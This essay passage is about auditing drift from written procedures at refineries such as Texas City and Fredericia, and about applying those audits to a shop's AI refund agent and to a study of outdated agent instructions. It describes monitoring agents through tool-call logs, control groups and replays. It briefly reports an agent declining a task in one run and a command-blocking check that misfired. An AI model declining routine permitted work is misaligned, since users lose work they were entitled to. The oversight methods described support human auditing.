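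This produces a dated list of approved changes, which helps an auditor just as a record of updates to the refund agent's prompt does. But the list leaves out gradual changes that nobody proposed.

The rule also exempts any "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A new pump can meet the old pump's specification and still behave differently with cold oil. The refund shop has a similar problem when its vendor points a floating alias at a new model, because the name in the agent's settings stays the same.

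### Records of bypassed safety devices and alarms

Operators sometimes have to switch off an alarm or an automatic shutdown so someone can test or repair equipment. A log of these bypasses should record who switched off which device, when, and when they restored it. HSE's offshore guide calls for each shift to tell the next about active bypasses, and suggests checking the log against the equipment itself. Whoever closes a repair job should also confirm in person that the device is back in service.

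Control systems can record when an alarm starts and when an operator acknowledges it, but the operator may have only pressed a button. In *Procedure management in refinery operations*, an article in the refining magazine PTQ, Cattarin (2026) notes that someone at Texas City acknowledged the tower's high-level alarm without acting on it. An auditor should therefore measure the time from each alarm to the first useful action, such as opening a valve.

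These records miss any device that someone disables without logging it. They also miss dangers for which nobody has set up an alarm.

### Comparing control-system records with the written steps

A plant's control system stores temperatures, pressures and valve positions throughout a start-up. To compare them with the procedure, an engineer turns each step into a condition that a program can test, such as "the temperature rises by no more than 50 degrees an hour". Operators at Texas City heated the unit 50% faster than the procedure allowed, which is easy for a program to detect. The program can run after every start-up and on the records of old ones.

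Vague instructions are harder to test. At a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, where a unit exploded in 2018, a procedure told operators to keep one pressure "a couple of pounds higher" than another. PTQ's article reports that employees disagreed about whether the phrase set only a minimum difference or also a maximum. A difference of ten pounds would satisfy the first reading but violate the second, so the engineer has to decide what the instruction means before counting departures from it.

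The comparison also misses steps that people do by hand, unless a sensor detects the result. Its accuracy depends on the instruments, which at Texas City showed the liquid level falling as the tower overfilled.

### Electronic procedures

With an electronic procedure, operators read each step on a mobile device and confirm when they have finished it, and the software records the time. The software can also log deviations and block further steps until the operator confirms a critical one.

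Crossbridge Energy's refinery in Fredericia, Denmark, used to keep its procedures in spreadsheets and print them for field use. Operators wrote notes on their copies, but nobody systematically added these to the master documents. Operators also radioed the control room after each action. The refinery began an electronic system in November 2022 and, according to PTQ's article, made it part of daily work within about a year. Supervisors can now follow each step as operators confirm it, and there is much less radio traffic.

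A confirmation shows that the operator tapped the screen, but not that the valve closed. An operator could do five steps from memory and confirm them all afterwards. The log would then show five taps within a few seconds for valves that are several minutes' walk apart. Auditors should look for such clusters and compare the taps with the control-system records. Blocking the next step until the operator confirms the current one can also encourage false confirmations if the current step is impossible.

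Much of the case for these systems comes from people who sell them. Cattarin works for Octave, a software company spun off from Hexagon. Octave's *Oil and Gas leader boosts visibility and agility by digitalizing procedural content* promotes its product, Tempo Operating Procedures, with the story of a customer with more than 3,000 procedures. An American Petroleum Institute audit had found gaps in the procedures at Fredericia. The refinery used the software to close them, and auditors later called the system exemplary. But Cattarin gives no figures for accidents or departures from procedure before and after, so his account doesn't show that operators now follow procedures more closely.

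### A ten-step start-up

In an invented plant, the start-up procedure has ten steps. Step 6 is to run a pump until oil flows steadily through the furnace, and step 7 is to light the burners. If the burners are on while the oil is still, the furnace's tubes can overheat and crack. An automatic shutdown normally prevents this, so an operator who wants to light the burners first has to bypass it. The plant has four start-ups a year, and these are the results over five years:

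| Start-ups | Pump first, as written | Burners first |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9 | 1 |
| 11–20 | 4 | 6 |

A ticked paper checklist could look the same for all 20 start-ups, because ticks don't show the order of the steps. The yearly certificates wouldn't show it either. The first three-year audit would come after start-up 12, when operators had lit the burners first at most three times, and the next would come a year after start-up 20. A supervisor who watched two of the last ten start-ups would have an 87% chance of seeing the wrong order at least once, if the operators worked as usual. A program that compared the control-system records with the procedure would flag the first case on the day it happened. The bypass log should also contain seven entries.

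If the seven cases had fallen at random among the 20 start-ups, the chance of finding one or none in the first ten would be only 2.9%. That is fairly strong evidence of a change if the plant was already concerned about this step. If it searched all ten steps for a rise, the chance of finding one this unlikely by luck alone could reach about 25%. But even one start-up with the burners lit and no oil flowing is dangerous enough to justify asking the operator why it happened, without waiting for statistical proof. The shop, by contrast, can learn almost nothing from one approved refund for a pulled thread.

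Next, the plant has to decide whether to correct the operators or the document. Maintenance records show that it replaced the pump after start-up 10. The new pump met the old specification, so the plant treated it as a replacement in kind and nobody reviewed the procedure. The four recent start-ups that followed the written order are especially useful, because they show whether that order still works:

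| Evidence | Suggests correcting the operators | Suggests correcting the document |
|---|---|---|
| Who lit the burners first | One crew | Every crew |
| The pump in the four start-ups that followed the document | Started normally | Stalled on cold oil |
| When it happened | In all weathers | Mostly on cold days |
| Operators' explanation | It saves 40 minutes | The pump can't move cold oil |

If the document is at fault, the plant can adopt the operators' informal method, but HSE advises doing so only if it doesn't compromise safety. Engineers might find that a low flame is harmless for ten minutes and rewrite the steps with that limit. If any flame is dangerous without flow, the plant could install a heater for the oil and keep the written order. Either solution needs its own management-of-change review.

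If operators are only saving time, the plant can retrain them and find out whether supervisors have been pressing them to hurry. It should also restrict who may bypass the shutdown, since HSE recommends designing the job so that shortcuts are difficult.

### How well these checks work

From 2007 to 2011, OSHA ran a special programme of refinery inspections, each of which took its staff about 1,000 hours. OSHA found an average of 11.2 violations per inspection and described compliance as "highly uneven". Primatech's *Refinery and Pilot Chemical NEP Citations* (2013) breaks down the citations by type. Operating procedures accounted for 174 citations (17.1% of the total), management of change for 92, and compliance audits for 41.

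The rule already required these refineries to certify their procedures every year and audit themselves every three years. Either these checks had missed many problems, or the companies had failed to correct what they found. According to Primatech, a consultancy, OSHA concluded that companies may have extensive written programmes but not put them fully into practice. The citations don't show how often operators departed from procedures, though, because a company can also break the rule by leaving something out of a document.

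Even perfect compliance checks would miss many failures. Cattarin cites three years of data from five refineries and petrochemical plants, in which $12 million in losses were attributed to procedure-related failures. In 29% of the failures, a procedure existed but people didn't follow it. In another 42.7%, the procedure didn't cover the situation the operator faced. Software that logs departures from written steps can't detect missing steps, so a plant also has to ask operators what the procedure leaves out.

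Managers may also have too favourable a view of daily work. JPT's *Overcoming the Operational Drift Threat Facing Oil and Gas* cites a Forrester study in which 76% of leaders believed process improvement was already part of daily operations, compared with 39% of frontline supervisors. The study measured opinions rather than compliance, but the gap is a reason not to rely on managers' accounts alone.

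This evidence shows that problems can continue while the paperwork is in order. It doesn't show which check prevents the most accidents, because none of it compares accident rates at similar plants with and without a particular check.

### Applying the checks to an agent

An agent is easier to observe than a plant operator. The harness can log every tool call in order, including steps equivalent to closing a valve by hand. It can also block a refund until the identity check succeeds, and record every time an employee overrides that rule. The shop can replay 200 claims in an afternoon, while the hypothetical plant had to wait five years for 20 start-ups.

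Talking through a task works less well with an AI agent than with a plant operator. An operator who says that the pump stalls on cold oil has probably seen it happen, and an engineer can test the explanation. An agent's stated reason is less reliable, so the auditor has to test it by replaying the decision.

Agents also differ from crews in that one new setting can alter every copy of an agent at once. If one of a plant's five crews starts lighting the burners first, the plant can compare it with the other four, which still follow the procedure. When the shop changes its agent's system prompt, all 100 decisions a day come from the changed agent. Any random sample will then include the new behaviour, but there is no unchanged group to compare it with.

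The shop can create a comparison group by keeping the old prompt for a tenth of its claims. Over 30 days, that group would include about 90 borderline claims, with 27 approvals at the old rate of 30%. The other 810 borderline claims would include 405 approvals if the new rate were 50%. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The comparison doesn't help if the vendor changes the model, because both groups would use the new one. Copies of the agent with separate memories can also start to make different decisions, much like crews that learn different habits.

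### When an agent's instructions go out of date

Agents' written instructions become outdated too. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Aliabadi (2026) studied a collection of files he used for job applications, language study and personal deadlines, which three AI tools edited every day under one shared set of rules. Over about six weeks he recorded 118 failures, 48 of them outdated statements in the documentation. He found 35 of those 48 on one day, when he ran two full audits, so the total depends heavily on how hard he looked.

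The collection already had a monthly audit, in which a language model compares the documentation with the files and their history of changes. To test it, Aliabadi restored a copy of the collection from just before he corrected 47 outdated statements, and ran the audit three times with each of three models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, but found only 49.6% of the statements per run on average. At least 93% of the problems reported in each run were real, so the main weakness was that the models missed problems.

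Sonnet's runs tended to miss the same statements, so repeating the audit helped less than one might expect. Its three runs together found 63.8% of the 47 statements, whereas three independent runs, each with a 49.6% chance of finding each statement, would find about 87%. The nine runs across the three models all missed the same 12 statements. The real detection rate may be even lower, because a language model had found 22 of the listed statements in an earlier audit.

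Together, the nine model runs found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that could be detected only from the history of changes. Aliabadi also planted some errors. Among them, the models found every incorrect schedule but missed two thirds of the wrong descriptions of what a program did.

Ordinary code was more dependable for facts that a program can check. When an agent added a new instruction file, it was supposed to update the file count everywhere the documentation mentioned it. Without an automatic check, the agent left at least one count wrong in each of three runs. With the check, it corrected every count in the two runs it completed and declined the task in the third. The refund shop could use the same kind of check to confirm that the returns period in the agent's instructions matches the one in the policy.

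Automatic checks can fail as well. One of Aliabadi's programs blocked a command that could destroy unsaved work, but missed the same command when it included extra options. It also blocked a harmless edit that quoted the command. A plant tests its automatic shutdowns for similar reasons, and the shop should test its refund limits the same way.

The rules also accumulated, like the warnings added to plant procedures after people are hurt. They grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. Aliabadi then cut them to 11,877 words by hand, but three weeks later they had grown again to 15,122.

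Some of the rules may no longer be necessary. One told agents to read the newest entry in a log before quoting a decision, because an agent had once quoted a decision that a later entry reversed. Aliabadi removed the rule and repeated the task three times with Sonnet 5.5, which read the newest entry every time. He recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule. His 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

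Three successful runs are weak evidence, however. An agent that makes the mistake 30% of the time would still avoid it in all three runs about a third of the time. The shop would need far more runs before removing a rule about identity checks. If the agent checked the customer's identity in each of 300 independent runs without the rule, the shop could be about 95% confident that the agent would skip the check on fewer than 1% of similar claims.
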